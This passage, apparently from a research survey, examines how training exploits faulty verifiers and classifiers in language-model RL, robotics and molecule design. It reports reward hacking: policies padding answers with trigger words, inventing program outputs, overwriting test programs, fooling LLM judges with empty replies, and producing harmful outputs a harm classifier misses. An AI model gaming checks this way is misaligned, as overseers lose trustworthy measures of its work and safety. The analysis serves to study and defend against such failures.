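| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The Qwen model lost 3.4 points when the verifier accepted half of all wrong answers at random, and 85 when it accepted wrong answers containing one particular word. The $J$ analysis rules out such a collapse. A verifier that accepts every right answer has a TPR of 1, so $J$ can't fall below zero and accuracy should never go down. The analysis fails here because it assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass.

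The two keywords had different effects because they came with different ways of answering. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word before working that was mostly correct. Soon nearly every answer passed, so every answer in a group had the same reward, all advantages were zero and learning stopped. Models rewarded for "python" learned to write something that looked like a program and, because they couldn't run code, make up the number it would print. The more they wrote this way, the less they did the arithmetic.

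Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with a trigger's *conditional advantage*. They score a batch of answers with the perfect verifier, work out each answer's advantage $A^*$, and average it over the set $S_t$ of answers that contain the trigger $t$:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y)$$

If half of all answers to a problem are right, right answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If 70 per cent of the answers containing a phrase are right, the phrase has a conditional advantage of 0.4. If only 30 per cent are right, it has a conditional advantage of −0.4.

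They then trained about 60 copies of the OLMo model, each with a different short phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Rewarded phrase | Share of answers with it at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

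Phrases that tended to appear with right answers spread along with them, and accuracy levelled off too early. Among phrases that tended to appear with wrong answers, the common ones led to collapse and the rarer ones mostly had no effect. While such a phrase is rare, most of the rewards go to right answers, so the model learns to answer correctly without the phrase, which disappears before it can become common.

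A trigger that the policy never produces can't harm training. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the keyword experiment with a model that had already learned to follow instructions, the model never wrote "python" in training, and it learned as well as with a perfect verifier. They also tried a verifier that accepted any answer whose length was within a certain range. Hitting the range reliably was difficult for the models, and in most cases the errors only slowed learning.

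Earlier training can make a trigger easier to find. In Gupta and Joshi's *Countdown-Code* (2026), models could cheat by overwriting the program that tested them. Two of eight models learned to do this from reinforcement learning alone, and their true reward stopped improving. Six models first learned from worked examples, 1.2 per cent of which contained cheating. Two of those six then began cheating within 100 steps, and their true reward collapsed.

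It also matters how reliably a trigger works. When "python" earned a reward only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally. A simple explanation is that a correct answer earned a reward every time, so it was more reliable than the keyword. Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the change to a low conditional advantage, but that can't be right, because conditional advantage comes from the perfect verifier's rewards and doesn't depend on how often the faulty one gives a reward.

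In two other results from Egashira and colleagues, the initial error rate was a poor guide to how well the model learned. One verifier accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer. Restricting it to near misses on one side, either too high or too low, removed many of the accepted errors but lowered the final accuracy, probably because the model learned to overshoot or undershoot consistently. Another verifier rejected every answer in English, so at the start it rejected almost all right answers and $J$ was close to zero. Qwen and OLMo both still learned the arithmetic after a delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to write answers whose language the identification program misclassified.

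The triggers in these experiments are artificial, and arithmetic is a narrow test. Within that setting, though, the results recurred across three random seeds and three training algorithms, and in a model with 32 billion parameters.

### The same number of errors, shared or scattered

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) kept the error rate constant and changed only how the errors were spread across problems. They trained a language model with about 100,000 parameters on the 64 multiplications from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. At one extreme, every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, and at the other, all 64 shared the same one.

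Before training, 12.8 per cent of the rewarded answers were wrong. The exact solution under a KL penalty raises the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, which would leave this share unchanged. In practice, the share fell to 2.5 per cent when each problem had its own wrong answer and ended at 16.0 per cent when all problems shared one. True accuracy was 97.4 per cent with separate wrong answers and 84.0 per cent with a shared one.

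This happens because the model uses the same weights for every problem. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts 11 only for 3 × 4. Whenever the model answers 11 to one of the other 63 problems, it gets no reward, and training makes 11 less likely for every problem, including 3 × 4. If the verifier accepts 11 for every problem, each reward for 11 makes that answer more likely on all 64. Li and colleagues tested this explanation by giving each problem its own parameters, and the effect disappeared.

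The harm from a verifier's errors depends on how often the model gives wrong answers that the verifier accepts. A mistake that the model rarely makes is harmless even if the verifier accepts it on many problems. Li and colleagues compared verifier repairs that removed the same number of errors, and the resulting models differed by up to 38 points in true accuracy. The better repairs target the mistakes that the model repeats across problems.

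The contrast between shared and scattered errors held at every learning rate where training was stable, but whether wrong answers became more common than at the start depended on the learning rate. The 16.0 per cent is an average over ten runs that ranged from 2 to 56 per cent, and the median was 11 per cent, slightly below the starting level. With a learning rate three times as high, the share of wrong answers rose by 60 percentage points when errors were shared. The model is also far smaller than any that people use, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for the specific numbers.

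### Which faults lead to which failures

The keyword experiments used a crude fault planted in the verifier, whereas *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* used faults that resemble the shortcuts developers take in practice. In its task, drawn from computer security, a set of rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the target of the request. The policy had to explain each decision by naming the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could work out the true causes exactly and score every explanation during training.

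The weakened verifier from the previous section, whose score rose while true quality fell, checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. Naming extra features never lowers such a score, so the policy padded its explanations with irrelevant ones. In a typical late example, it named eight features when only three mattered. A second verifier checked that no true cause was missing but did not penalise irrelevant features, and it led to the same padding. Its score ended at 0.97 and the true score at 0.69.

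Another verifier checked only whether the policy had correctly said "allow" or "block". The policy could do that from the start, so all its answers passed, and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Random mistakes in reading which features an explanation named weakened the training signal. A verifier that couldn't distinguish some closely related features did no noticeable harm, and neither did a language model used as a judge.

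Before training, the researchers measured each verifier's *selection error*, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. It was 0.50 for the allow-or-block check, 0.21 for the check that rewarded padding and at most 0.05 for the verifier that confused related features. The direction of the errors also mattered. At the same selection error, verifiers that scored explanations too generously did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too harshly.

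Selection error and its direction, together with a short trial run to see how often the reward hits its maximum, predicted the kind of failure well but its size poorly. The check that rewarded padding lowered true quality in all ten repeat runs, and in seven of them by more than chance could easily explain. The size of the drop varied between runs, and five planned follow-up tests didn't explain why.

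### When the verifier is a language model

Rule-based verifiers for mathematics mostly reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, while language models used as judges more often accept wrong ones. In an example Gupta and Joshi take from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards* (2025), a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones, giving a $J$ of 0.90. A language model judge rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones, giving 0.50. If the judge's errors were random, training with it would only be slower.

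A classifier's errors often aren't random. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges on replies that contained no solution. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6 per cent of them, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8 per cent, GPT-4o 14.6 per cent and o1 6.0 per cent. All four models are from 2024, so current judges may do better. When the researchers used a vulnerable judge as the reward, 94 per cent of the policy's outputs became the same empty text. In another study, *AdvJudge-Zero*, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed in a similar way, although nobody had shown the policy what to write.

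Higher accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't reliably prevent a system from exploiting a classifier's errors. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that language model verifiers were more accurate than rules on existing answers but easier to exploit, and that a judge fine-tuned for verification led to worse results in training. A verifier that gave a verdict without writing out reasoning was harder to exploit. Accuracy still matters. In *VerifyBench* (2025), judges that were at most 81 per cent accurate left a policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92 per cent accurate improved it.

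### Reconciling "harmless" with "destructive"

Two papers seem to disagree about how much errors matter, but Gupta and Joshi argue that both are right because each studied a different kind of error. *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (2026) reports that reversing the rewards for up to 15 per cent of groups of answers kept the best result within 2 points of clean training. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found losses that grew steadily with the share of bad labels and reached 11.4 per cent.

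Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had given, rather than reversing rewards at random. If a reference answer is a random number, the model will rarely produce it, so the problem contributes little to training. But a wrong answer that the model already tends to give will be rewarded repeatedly. Each wrong answer belongs to a single problem, so the model can't use it as a general trick, and accuracy declines gradually instead of collapsing. According to the survey, the average loss across five sets of mathematics problems was 1.5 points with a tenth of the labels wrong and 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

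Zhu and Kang's model, trained with every label wrong, did about as well as the untrained model on MATH-500 when given one attempt per problem. "Destructive" therefore means that training lost most of its benefit. Training also did some damage, since the trained model solved fewer problems than the untrained one when given several attempts at each. Rewarding the model only for formatting its answers correctly worked better than using the wrong labels.

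This account doesn't explain some results. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used nearly the same kind of bad label, the model's most common wrong answer to each problem. Its Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the labels were wrong, while its Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems. Since the kind of error is nearly the same in both papers, the model and the training setup must matter too.

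The effect of reversing individual verdicts is also unclear. Lv and colleagues say this hardly affects the final result, and that only reversing all the verdicts on a problem counts as real noise. According to the survey, however, *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* found that reversing 10 per cent of individual verdicts lowered the result by 3.0 to 4.7 points, more than reversing all the verdicts in 15 per cent of groups. The $J$ formula doesn't explain that either, since $J$ is 0.8 for the individual reversals and 0.7 for the groups.

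Large losses from random errors are easier to explain. *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2026) reports losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Its runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty, either of which can turn slower learning into a lower final score. They also left out clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how far one update can move the policy. In a short test, restoring clipping recovered about 6 points.

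Ordinary faults in real verifiers aren't always exploitable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on programming problems with unit tests that let some wrong programs through. The faulty tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged, and the share of wrong programs among those that passed didn't grow over 800 training steps. Although the errors were systematic, the policy apparently never learned a repeatable way to exploit them.

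Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a policy can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. The controlled experiments support this strongly, because they change the kind of error while holding the rate fixed, or lower the rate and get a worse result. It is uncertain how far the conclusion applies beyond these experiments. Of the 46 surveyed studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most use mathematics problems. Few of the policies have more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results depend on one run or one pairing of policy and judge. The studies' methods differ so much that the survey compares only the direction of their results, not the size. The survey found no training studies of verifiers for AI agents that carry out long tasks with software tools.

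## What has happened in robotics and molecule design?

Unlike the researchers who chose the faults in the verifier experiments, people who train robots or design drugs start with a classifier whose faults they don't know. A person can easily check whether a robot has put a book on a shelf, so the robot studies report true success rates. Finding out whether a new molecule acts on a protein requires making it in a laboratory, and the molecule studies below rely on other classifiers instead.

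### Why a robot ends up in unfamiliar states

A success classifier for a robot usually supplies a reward at every moment of an attempt. If $s_t$ is what the camera sees at step $t$, the policy maximises the average of

$$\sum_t \log p(\text{success}\mid s_t).$$

Suppose a robot arm has to push a mug onto a coaster. The classifier was trained on pictures of the mug on the coaster, labelled as successes, and pictures of the arm moving at random, labelled as failures. It gives those failures a 0.001 probability of success. No training picture shows the arm blocking the camera's view of the coaster, and the classifier happens to give that picture a probability of 0.5. If the reward at each step is the natural log of the probability, an attempt of 50 steps totals about −345 when the arm moves at random and −35 when it blocks the view. Real success would total nearly 0, but it takes a precise push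 that the robot may not discover for hours, and it can discover the improvement from blocking the view at once.

The classifier's failure examples came from one way of behaving, and training rewards the policy for behaving differently. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* argues that the amount of exploitation depends strongly on which failure examples the classifier was trained on, and that a fixed classifier is safe only if those examples cover every state the robot could reach. It isn't possible to collect such a complete set of examples for camera images.

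### VICE: counting the policy's own states as failures

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, proposed a method known as VICE, which collects the failures automatically. The user supplies only examples of success. The method then repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Train the classifier to tell the success examples from these records, labelling everything the policy did as a failure.
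3. Update the policy against the new classifier.

If the arm learns to block the camera, those pictures are labelled as failures in the next round, so their score drops and the policy has to change.

The obvious worry is that the method will also label real successes as failures once the robot starts to succeed. Write $e(s)$ for how common a state is among the success examples and $v(s)$ for how common it is among the policy's records. With equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier returns

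$$\frac{e(s)}{e(s)+v(s)}.$$

For the blocked camera $e(s)$ is 0, so the score is 0. A mug on a coaster appears in both sets, so its score falls only to ½ when the two frequencies match. VICE also builds the policy's own action probabilities into the classifier, which has the form $D=p/(p+\pi)$. The reward is then

$$\log D-\log(1-D)=\log p(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

The first term is the learned estimate of success, and the second encourages varied behaviour. Separating them keeps the estimate usable after the policy starts to succeed.

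Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier, which they trained on the same success examples and an equal number of states from a random policy. They used three simulated tasks: moving a point through a maze, walking a four-legged "ant" to a goal 3 metres away, and pushing a cylinder with a robot arm. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five trials, so lower is better. The last column is for a robot that received a reward of 1 inside the true goal region and 0 elsewhere.

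| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

These figures are for a reward designed to make the robot be at the goal at every step. When Fu and colleagues required it only to reach the goal at least once, VICE and the fixed classifier ranked in the same order, and the ant with the fixed classifier finished 3.93 from the goal, apparently farther away than it had started. The difference in the maze is small compared with the variation between trials, but the other two differences are large.

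VICE did better than the true success signal on two tasks because the true signal gives no guidance until the robot reaches the goal region by chance, while a learned score can rise as the robot gets closer. The fixed classifier may have failed for a similar reason, because its score was too flat away from the goal for the robot to learn anything, or it may have failed because the policy exploited it. The final distances don't distinguish between the two. The 2019 robotics paper notes that neural networks tend to switch abruptly from "failure" to "success", and describes smoothing its classifiers by training them on blends of two pictures with blended labels.

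### Asking a person about the highest-scoring states

VICE needs many examples of success (between 500 and 10,000 in those tasks), partly because it treats a success that looks unlike all of them as a failure. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* reduces this number by having a person label some states during training. At fixed intervals, the person sees a picture of the highest-scoring state since the last label and says whether the task is complete. The program adds the answer to the training data and updates the classifier.

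More often, programs that choose their own questions ask about the cases they are least sure of. The researchers found that this worked poorly. A policy can exploit only accepted errors, which are high-scoring states by definition, so asking about a state with a middling score is mostly wasted effort. In the earlier example at $b=1$, only 2.3 per cent of random outputs are accepted errors, but the highest-scoring of 100 outputs is an accepted error about 90 per cent of the time.

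The researchers tested the method on a real robot arm with three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box, and putting a book into any empty slot on a shelf. For each task they provided 80 pictures of success and answered 25, 50 and 75 questions respectively, over one and a half to four hours of practice. They then gave each trained policy ten attempts:

| Task | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | Both |
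|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Cloth | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

VICE already counts every visited state as a failure, so when the two methods are combined, a person's "no" changes nothing, but a "yes" adds a new example of success. The person's answers therefore correct cases where the classifier wrongly rejects a success, and VICE corrects cases where it wrongly accepts a failure.

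The fixed classifier's failure on all three tasks matches the paper's simulations, in which it failed in four of five runs at opening a door and in most runs at picking up a ball. The ranking of the methods in the two middle columns is much less certain. In simulation, both methods succeeded in some runs and failed in others on the same task, so ten attempts by one trained policy can't show which method is better.

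### What later robot systems kept

Luo and colleagues included both VICE and an ordinary fixed classifier in their SERL software, but they didn't use VICE on the three tasks they reported. Fixed classifiers supplied the reward for threading a cable through a clip and for moving an object between bins, while a hand-written rule supplied it for the circuit-board task. All the policies succeeded in 100 out of 100 attempts.

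A fixed classifier had failed on every real task in 2019, but one worked here, probably because the policy stayed close to states that the classifier had seen. The robots in SERL began with 20 human demonstrations, and half of the data in each update came from earlier recordings such as these. For the cable task, the arm also started each attempt within a square 20 centimetres wide. The paper doesn't test whether these choices kept the policy close to familiar states. Developers of later systems kept VICE's idea that the classifier needs examples of failure from the places the policy will go, but had people supply them, as with Johannsmeier and Narang's near misses.

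Even imperfect learned feedback can also be far better than a reward for success alone. In simulated surgery, *Phase-and-First-Arrival VLM Feedback for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Manipulation* (2026) used a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to identify from sets of seven pictures which phase of the task the robot had reached and when it first got there. Policies trained with this feedback succeeded 75.2 per cent of the time on average across five tasks, compared with 12.3 per cent for a reward given only on completion and 88.6 per cent for feedback with the true phases. The model's mistakes therefore lowered the success rate by about 13 points, much less than the gain from its feedback. In another comparison, asking GPT-5.4 for a phase and an arrival time instead of a single score raised success from 76.8 to 84.2 per cent.

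### A reward made from the robot's own features

Some researchers have looked for a success signal inside the policy. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that translates another network's internal activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) uses one with 2,048 features, keeping the 64 most active, to study which features accompany success and failure. A feature that accompanies success could in principle serve as a reward.

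In 2026, *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* tested feature scores as a way to choose actions for Octo-Base, a robot policy, in simulation. Some features tracked the phase of the task and, in a small pilot, its outcome. The policy then proposed several short action sequences, and the researchers chose the one with the highest feature score, a form of best-of-n. The chosen sequences scored much higher than randomly chosen ones, but the robot completed only one of four attempts, the same as when the choice was random or used random features. The unmodified policy completed all four, and the researchers' own sampling procedure without reranking completed three of four.

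With only four attempts, a gap this large in the same direction would turn up about 24 per cent of the time even if reranking and plain sampling were equally good. The experiment also used starting conditions in which the unmodified policy always succeeded, so the reward could not improve on it. Random choice did just as badly, so we can't attribute the drop to selecting for the features. The experiment shows that the score was easy to raise but gives no sign that raising it helped.

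### The molecule experiment of Renz and colleagues

Drug designers often train a classifier on molecules that laboratories have already tested against a protein, then let a program search for new molecules that the classifier considers active. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, examined whether the search finds real activity or takes advantage of quirks in the classifier. They divided the tested molecules at random into two halves, each with the same share of active ones, and trained three classifiers:

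- The *optimisation classifier* learned from the first half, and its score guided the search.
- The *model control* learned from the same half but started from a different random seed.
- The *data control* learned from the second half.

The two controls scored the molecules the search produced but did not influence the search. If the search finds features that really make a molecule active, all three scores should rise together. A gap between the scores from the optimisation classifier and the model control suggests a quirk of one classifier, and a gap with the data control can also come from a quirk of the training data.

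The experiment covered three proteins that matter in medicine: the dopamine receptor DRD2, and the enzymes EGFR and JAK2. The datasets were small:

| Protein | Molecules | Active molecules |
|---|---|---|
| DRD2 | 842 | 59 |
| EGFR | 842 | 40 |
| JAK2 | 667 | 140 |

Each EGFR classifier thus had only about 20 active molecules to learn from. All the classifiers were random forests, which are collections of decision trees that check whether a molecule contains particular small fragments. The score is the share of trees that classify the molecule as active. Renz and colleagues ran each of three search methods ten times per protein. One mutated and recombined molecules, one generated them as strings of text and retrained on its own best results, and one moved through a numerical map of possible molecules.

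The optimisation score rose faster than both control scores for every protein and every search method. According to *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the paper, the data control score lagged further behind than the model control score and sometimes fell while the optimisation score was still rising. The molecules also came to resemble those in the first half of the data more than those in the second. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting biases of the optimisation classifier and its data, and advised stopping a search when the control scores stop rising.

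### The reply from Langevin and colleagues

This conclusion assumes that the three classifiers would agree on high-scoring molecules that didn't come from a search. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, pointed out that nobody had checked this assumption.

There is good reason to doubt this, because the regressional effect applies here too. If molecules that score 0.2 above average on one classifier typically score 0.1 above average on the other, those that score 0.6 above average on the first may score only 0.3 above on the second. The gap between the two scores then grows as the first score rises, even if every molecule comes from the original dataset.

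To measure the gap, Langevin and colleagues set aside a tenth of each dataset before training any classifier. The held-out sets contained very few high-scoring molecules, so the researchers enlarged each set tenfold with close chemical relatives. They didn't need to know whether the added molecules were active, because they were only comparing classifiers. For the highest-scoring molecules, the scores from the optimisation classifier and the data control differed by about 0.3 on average. With EGFR, even the molecules that the optimisation classifier scored highest, between 0.5 and 0.6, scored below 0.2 on the data control.

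They then repeated the original searches and worked out what control scores to expect. If $S_o$ is the optimisation score and $S_c$ a control score, the expected distribution at step $t$ of a search is

$$P_t(S_c)=\sum_{S_o}P_{\text{held out}}(S_c\mid S_o)\,P_t(S_o).$$

Langevin and colleagues sorted the held-out molecules into 25 bands by optimisation score. For each molecule the search produced, they drew ten control scores from the matching band. The middle 95 per cent of these draws gave a range for each step, and the actual control scores of the search's molecules never fell below it. They also found that for EGFR and DRD2, two of the three proteins, the top-scoring held-out molecules already resembled the first half of the data more than the second, which answers the other argument for exploitation in those two cases.

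This test is fairly lenient because it compares the *average* control score in a search with the range for *individual* molecules, which is much wider than the range expected for an average. If ordinary molecules in a band had control scores from 0.05 to 0.6 and averaged 0.3, a search whose molecules averaged 0.1 would still pass, although something would clearly have gone wrong. The test also depends on having comparable molecules. No held-out EGFR molecule scored above 0.6, so the held-out set can't show what control scores to expect above that.

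### Searches with classifiers that agree

Langevin and colleagues also built two cases in which the classifiers agreed from the start. For an enzyme called ALDH1, they matched 128 molecules into 64 pairs that were as similar as possible, and split each pair between the two halves. Each half had 18 active and 46 inactive molecules. For JAK2, they kept the data but changed the forests, using 200 trees instead of 100 and requiring each final branch to cover at least three molecules instead of one, which makes it harder for a tree to memorise a single molecule. The three search methods then produced molecules whose optimisation and control scores stayed close.

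The result shows that a growing gap isn't inevitable, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because Langevin and colleagues also changed where the searches started. Renz and colleagues had started from a random sample of a large public database, whereas Langevin and colleagues started from the held-out molecules. They argue that this is the proper starting point, since a search that starts elsewhere gives the classifier unfamiliar molecules from the beginning. That is reasonable, but some of the improvement may have come from keeping the search near the training data, in which case unfamiliar molecules were part of the original problem.

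Another weakness of the ALDH1 control is that two classifiers trained on near-identical molecules will tend to make the same mistakes, just as a gold model can share errors with a proxy. Their agreement shows that the search didn't exploit a quirk of one half of the data, but it could still have exploited a quirk common to both halves.

In the abstract of their preprint, *Explaining and avoiding failures modes in goal-directed generation*, Langevin and colleagues attribute the divergence to the predictive models "and not the goal-directed generation algorithms". The body of the published paper says more cautiously that the initial disagreement can explain the divergence, and that the searches may still exploit biases. Even in the new cases, one search method produced molecules that no chemist would want, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds. All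 three classifiers rated these molecules similarly. They had been trained only to predict activity, so they could classify a molecule as active even if it was unstable or impossible to make.

Renz and colleagues showed that the score guiding a search is higher than the scores other, equally good classifiers give the same molecules, which a drug designer needs to know whatever the cause. They didn't show that the search had found anything worse than ordinary high-scoring molecules. Langevin and colleagues showed that part of the gap, and possibly all of it, exists before any search, so researchers need to measure the gap on held-out molecules before attributing it to exploitation. The disagreement is partly about words. When a search picks out molecules that one classifier happens to overrate, Renz and colleagues call it exploitation and Langevin and colleagues call it a weakness of the classifier.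 Either way, the designer ends up with overrated molecules. Neither paper reports laboratory tests of the new molecules, so we can't tell from them how many were active.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

*Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design*, a 2025 review, lists reward hacking among the main difficulties of searching for molecules with a scoring function. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* (2026) adds that a flawed score does limited damage when it only ranks finished molecules, and more when it steers their design. Researchers still sometimes measure success with the classifier they optimised against. In one test of *ActivityDiff*, a 2026 method that uses classifiers to guide molecule generation, they generated 10,000 molecules for each of six proteins and scored them with the trained classifiers. Such a test can show that the guidance changes the classifiers'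 predictions as intended, but not that the molecules have the predicted activity.

Whether an error matters also depends on which structures the generator can produce. *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) used a reward designed for one crystal generator, Chemeleon2, to train another. The reward has no term for the number of chemical elements. That hardly mattered for Chemeleon2, where single-element crystals made up 1.0 per cent of the structures that met the success criteria. The share was 7.5 per cent for the second generator, which writes the composition directly.

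A more ambitious approach is to reward a design only when the classifier's prediction is reliable. van Weesep, Chankeshwara and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence is the key*, tried this with cyclic peptides, ring-shaped chains of amino acids that could become drugs if they can pass through cell membranes. Their classifier was trained on 6,876 peptides, of which 4,648 were permeable. It correctly identified 90 per cent of the permeable peptides and had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 78 per cent. It therefore misclassified about a third of the non-permeable peptides as permeable.

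Van Weesep and colleagues measured reliability by *conformal prediction*, which compares each new case with labelled examples kept back for calibration. It gives each peptide two numbers, $P_1$, the support for "permeable", and $P_0$, the support for "non-permeable". If 35 of 100 permeable calibration peptides got a probability of permeability no higher than the new peptide's, $P_1$ is about 0.35. If 10 of 100 non-permeable ones got a probability at least as high as the new peptide's, $P_0$ is about 0.10. They called a peptide confidently permeable if $P_1$ was above 0.2 and $P_0$ was below 0.2. For new peptides drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set, the method rules out the true class at most about 20 per cent of the time.

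The researchers had a generator fill in missing amino acids in 149 test peptides. When they used the classifier's plain probability as the reward, its average rose from 0.51 to 0.87 over 350 steps, but far fewer peptides were confidently permeable than the classifier labelled permeable. Average $P_0$ fell only from 0.35 to 0.23, still above the limit. Rewarding $P_1$ alone or low $P_0$ alone did worse. A "soft" reward, which gave full credit for meeting both conditions and partial credit for meeting one, worked best. With it, half of the valid peptides were confidently permeable after about 150 steps. It worked well for peptides of 6, 7, 8 and 10 amino acids, but the confidently permeable share never reached half for those of 9, 11 and 12, which are rarer in the training data.

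The improvement is smaller than it sounds, because the soft reward also led to fewer valid peptides, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the two rewards in the *number* of confidently permeable ones. Each reward also did better on its own measure. The plain reward produced more peptides that the classifier labelled permeable, while the soft reward produced a higher proportion that passed conformal prediction.

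Conformal prediction has a deeper limitation as a defence against exploitation, because its guarantee requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the calibration set, and optimisation is meant to change that distribution. In this study, $P_1$ and $P_0$ also depend only on the classifier's own probability, so with a single classifier, "confidently permeable" would just mean that this probability passed a stricter threshold. Van Weesep and colleagues average over ten classifiers, which helps when the ten disagree, but a strange peptide that all ten misclassify as permeable would count as a confident success. They suggest measuring chemical similarity to known peptides instead, which would at least detect that such a peptide is strange. Their experiments so far have all been virtual, so nobody knows how many of the approved peptides would cross a membrane.

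## Do constraints defined by a classifier stay satisfied?

Suppose a developer trains a language model under a limit on its average score from a harm classifier. When the developer later says that the constraint is satisfied, this can mean three different things:

- The measured constraint holds in training. The classifier's average score is within the limit on the prompts that trained the policy.
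- The measured constraint holds on new inputs. The same classifier gives an average within the limit on prompts from outside the training set.
- The true constraint holds. The policy's outputs are harmful no more often than the designer intended.

If a policy stays within a classifier-measured limit on the training prompts, whether it also does so on new prompts is a statistical question, because the classifier stays the same. Establishing that the policy stays within the limit on actual harm is harder. If the classifier wrongly accepts all of the policy's harmful outputs, more measurements with the same classifier will not reveal them.

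### How a limit differs from a reward

If a policy is rewarded for a classifier's score, a higher score always increases its reward. A limit removes much of this incentive. Suppose a developer allows the classifier to flag up to 1 per cent of outputs. Once the rate is down to 0.9 per cent, reducing it to 0.1 per cent adds no reward, so the limit does not push training towards outputs that look abnormally safe.

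Some of the incentive to exploit the classifier's errors returns when the limit applies to an average score and the policy is right at the limit. Chittepu and colleagues, who study how to choose among a model's replies, use a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to weigh harm against helpfulness. For a given $\lambda$, the best policy exactly maximises $r-\lambda c$ under a KL penalty, where $r$ is the helpfulness score and $c$ is the cost model's harm score. They prove that this policy's average cost never rises as $\lambda$ rises. If the limit already holds at $\lambda=0$, the best $\lambda$ is zero and the constraint has no effect. Otherwise, the best $\lambda$ makes the average cost equal the limit, and a binary search finds it. For one Llama model, it was 0.6. At that value, a harmful reply that the cost model mistakenly scores at −10 is worth 6 extra points of helpfulness, because it lowers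 the average and so lets other replies exceed the limit.

A constraint also leaves the task reward in place. If a user asks for help with something dangerous, a full answer may well score higher for helpfulness than a refusal. Training then favours full answers, and the constraint discourages only those the classifier labels as harmful.

### Accepted violations when violating pays

Suppose 2 per cent of the base policy's outputs violate a rule, and the classifier catches 95 per cent of these violations. For simplicity, assume it never rejects a compliant output. Then 98 per cent of outputs are compliant, 1.9 per cent are violations the classifier catches, and 0.1 per cent are violations it accepts.

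It takes very little divergence to make the accepted violations common. If they rise to 5 per cent and all other outputs keep their relative shares, the KL divergence is

$$0.05\log\frac{0.05}{0.001}+0.95\log\frac{0.95}{0.999}\approx0.15\text{ nats}.$$

Raising the true violation rate from 2 to 5 per cent takes 0.17 nats of KL divergence if the violations the classifier catches disappear at the same time. Raising it to 50 per cent takes about 2.8 nats, which is what the usual formula gives for best-of-44 sampling. In either case, the measured violation rate can be zero.

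Whether training moves in this direction depends on the task reward. Let a violating output earn 1 point more than a compliant one, let each caught violation cost $\lambda$ points, and set $\beta$ to 0.25. Relative to compliant outputs, the exact solution makes accepted violations $e^{1/0.25}\approx55$ times as likely as before, and caught violations $e^{(1-\lambda)/0.25}$ times as likely:

| | Compliant | Caught violations | Accepted violations |
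|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| No penalty ($\lambda=0$) | 47.3% | 50.1% | 2.6% |
| Limit of 0.5% on caught violations ($\lambda\approx1.32$) | 94.2% | 0.5% | 5.3% |
| Very large $\lambda$ | 94.7% | 0% | 5.3% |

The constraint is worth having here, since without it more than half of the outputs would be violations. But no value of $\lambda$ removes the violations that the classifier accepts, because the penalty never applies to them. Once the penalty has removed the others, the classifier catches none of the final policy's violations, although it caught 95 per cent of the base policy's. The accepted violations also double as a share of outputs, because all the remaining outputs become more common.

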